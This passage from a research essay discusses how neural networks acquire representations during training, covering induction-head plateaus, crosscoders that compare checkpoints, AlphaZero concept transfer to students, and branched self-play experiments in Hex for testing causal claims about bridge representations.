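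In the image task, the sudden improvement normally took about 200,000 training steps. An induction head depends on a first-layer head that passes information from each item to the next. Supplying perfect attention for the first-layer head made little difference, but supplying the whole first-layer computation shortened this to about 75,000 steps. When the team supplied everything needed to find the matching image, the network only had to learn to copy the label, and the plateau and sudden improvement disappeared.

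These experiments can also identify what slows learning. The network took longer to succeed with more image classes or more labels. When the other parts were supplied, more classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching.

In Hex, the clamp could write bridge information into the activations from the start of training. A simple program can find every bridge on a board, but its perfect answers would give the network better information than it ever computes itself. If the signal also marked the empty cell that needs a stone, it would nearly reveal the move. A fairer test would copy the values that a later checkpoint computes for the same board.

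If correct replies then appear much earlier than usual, missing information about bridges was holding the network back. If they don't, the readout may have been the obstacle. He and colleagues tested the readout separately by training small language models from the same starting parameters on the same text in the same order. They changed only the readout's learning rate, setting it to 0.25, 1 or 4 times the usual value. A higher rate shortened the delay between information becoming available in the activations and the model's answers reflecting it, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

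The same experiment would suit an AlphaZero-style network. Making the policy head learn faster should make the correct replies appear earlier in training if the bridge information is already in the torso, and should make little difference if it isn't. The policy head's gradients also pass through the torso, so the researcher should use probes to check that the representation still develops at the usual point in training.

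### Finding features that are new

The methods so far require a researcher to choose a concept in advance. A crosscoder can suggest what to test instead, by describing the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Let z_c be the activations of checkpoint c on some input. The crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c z_c + b)

ẑ_c = D_c f + b_c

where f lists how strongly each feature is present, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and ẑ_c is the crosscoder's reconstruction of z_c. Training adjusts the matrices E_c and D_c and the constants b and b_c to make the reconstructions accurate while using few features for each input. Each feature has its own column in D_c, which gives its direction in checkpoint c. If that column is close to zero for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, the feature is new.

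Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this to language models that were learning to make verbs agree with their subjects. For each feature, they estimated how far the log-odds of the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero, and compared checkpoints with the ratio

|late effect| / (|early effect| + |late effect|)

If a feature's effect is 0.02 early in training and 0.38 late, the ratio of the late effect to the sum of the two is 0.95, so nearly all of the feature's influence is new. But the ratio doesn't account for the direction of the effect. A feature that makes the wrong verb more likely early on and the right one more likely later can score 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect didn't change.

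Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training, then stayed level. But features continued to appear, and many mattered for agreement only in the final checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens. This is good evidence that networks do change how they produce the same behaviour. Ablating one of these late features might lower accuracy, even though the feature appeared too late to have caused the rise.

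Bayazit and colleagues estimated most of the effects from gradients, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee a causal relationship. Researchers should therefore confirm the most important results by removing the features. They should also check that features that appear new are new. The crosscoder computes f from all the checkpoints together, so one feature may cover information that the early checkpoint spread over several others. Training a probe for the same information at the early checkpoint would help rule this out.

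Adding a new feature's direction to the old network can also show whether that network already had a suitable readout for it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports such a test on language models before and after further training. In a case about abortion in Kansas, adding the main new direction to the original model produced answers that favoured approval, and subtracting it produced answers that favoured rejection. The original model could evidently already respond to the direction. In the further-trained model, even subtracting the direction led to claims of approval, so the edit was not a specific test of the feature in that model.

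None of this explains why a feature formed. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which also tracks features through Pythia's training, calls its evidence on that question correlational. In Hex, a crosscoder would be most useful for listing candidate features, which researchers could then block in a new training run.

### Did AlphaZero's student learn a concept or only moves?

The closest thing to such an experiment with AlphaZero is in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, published in PNAS in 2025. They transferred concepts from a trained AlphaZero to an earlier checkpoint by training that checkpoint on example positions.

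To find complex concepts, they took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept only positions where the two preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a weaker one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

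Schut and colleagues used each direction to select a set of example positions. The student was the latest checkpoint that chose the same move as the teacher, the final AlphaZero, in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions to reduce the KL divergence between its move probabilities and the teacher's, then counted how often the two chose the same move in the rest.

The student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 training epochs of self-play. It can't have memorised the answers, because the test positions were new. However, these results describe only a small share of the candidate concepts, because the rule for choosing a student eliminated 97.6% of them.

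The experiment shows that the student learned moves from the examples, but not that it acquired the teacher's representation. The student was trained on the teacher's move probabilities, and the test counted only matching moves. The student might have formed the same concept as the teacher, learned to give more weight to information it already had, or learned a simple rule that happened to fit the examples. Positions chosen for one concept may call for similar moves, which would make such a rule easier to learn from them than from random positions.

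The paper has some evidence that such directions influence play. For concepts that people had labelled, such as strategic themes in chess puzzles, strengthening the direction in AlphaZero's activations could make it solve more of the relevant puzzles. But this was tested on AlphaZero itself, not on a student after teaching.

Two further experiments could separate the possibilities. In one, researchers would freeze the student's torso and train only its policy head on the examples. If the student learned just as well, it didn't need a new representation. In the other, they would train the student to reproduce the teacher's activations along v without showing it any moves. If the teacher's moves then appeared, the representation and the student's existing readout were enough to produce them. If they didn't, the student might still need to learn how to use the representation.

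The same question arises for the four chess grandmasters in the study. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations for a set of puzzles, they matched its moves on new puzzles 6 to 42 percentage points more often. They may have learned new concepts, as some of their comments suggest, but the score again measures only how often their moves matched AlphaZero's.

### Branching a self-play run

A researcher could test how a representation affects learning in self-play by training three branches from one checkpoint, taken just before the network begins to defend bridges. Each branch should start with the same parameters, training algorithm state and buffer of recent games. One would continue normally, one would have its bridge information blocked, and the third would have an equal amount of unrelated information blocked.

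According to *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), the Leela Chess Zero project publishes checkpoints from its training runs. Those checkpoints would be enough to copy activations or fit a crosscoder, but branching a run faithfully also requires the training games and the optimiser's state, which holds running totals that affect the next updates. Hex is a more practical place to start, since Jones trained about 200 Hex networks for one study.

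At first the branches would learn from the same games, but each would increasingly learn from its own play. The length of the games could also change. In the set-up described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, play stops early in 80% of games if the value head gives one side an expected score of 5% or less, so a blocked value head may cause different games to stop early.

To measure how much of the block's effect comes from these changes in the games, the researcher could train a second pair of branches on a recording of the normal branch's games and search results. Suppose the four branches end with these rates of correct replies without search (again, the numbers are invented):

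| Training games | Normal network | Blocked network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Recorded | 84% | 60% | 24 points |

The block causes a 24-point drop even when both networks learn from the same games. The drop grows by another 26 points when the blocked network learns from its own games. The test also needs a normal network that learns from recorded games, because learning from another network's games may by itself make a network do worse. This normal network should see the recorded games in a different order, or it would just repeat the original run.

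Recorded games make the test easier for the blocked network, because their search results came from a network with bridge information and often point to the correct reply. If the blocked network still fails to learn that reply, the case for the representation as the cause is stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) is a precedent for training on recorded self-play. It trained chess networks on a fixed set of Leela's games, but only games from after Leela's strength had levelled off. This experiment would need games from the period when the network that played them was learning about bridges.

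The researcher should test every branch with and without search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated checkpoints from a 408,500-step run both ways, using the policy alone and then a small search. In Hex, search can find a winning reply by trying it, so a blocked network might fail without search and pass with it. Its policy head would then learn from those successful searches and might find another way to choose the move. The block must also stay on whenever the search uses the network, or the search would put the missing information back into the training data.

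Finally, the experiment needs repeating with different random seeds, including several runs from the start of training, because branches from one checkpoint share its peculiarities. If normal branches first reached 50% correct replies anywhere between steps 40,000 and 60,000, a single blocked branch that got there at step 65,000 would be weak evidence of a delay.

### A result that would refute the causal claim

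The claim that acquiring bridge information caused the new replies would be false if, across many seeds and without search, the blocked branches began making those replies at the same time as the control branches. Probes, including nonlinear ones, would also have to show that the block worked. If they could still find bridge information in a later layer, the experiment would not have tested the claim.

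If the blocked branches learned the replies later than the others, the representation affected the timing but was not necessary for learning them. If they never learned the replies but their other skills developed normally, that would strongly support the claim.

A blocked network that learned the correct replies on time might have found a substitute that the original network never used. To check whether the original network used the representation, the researcher could remove the bridge information from it at the checkpoint where its correct replies began. If the replies disappeared, the original network was using the representation, although it could have learned the replies without it. If they remained, and no backup had taken over, the original network was not using the representation for those replies.

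A small effect from inserting the representation, like the 20% in the worked example, would not refute the claim, because the early network may not have had a readout for it yet. For the same reason, supplying the representation early might not speed up learning, even if the network needs it to learn the replies.
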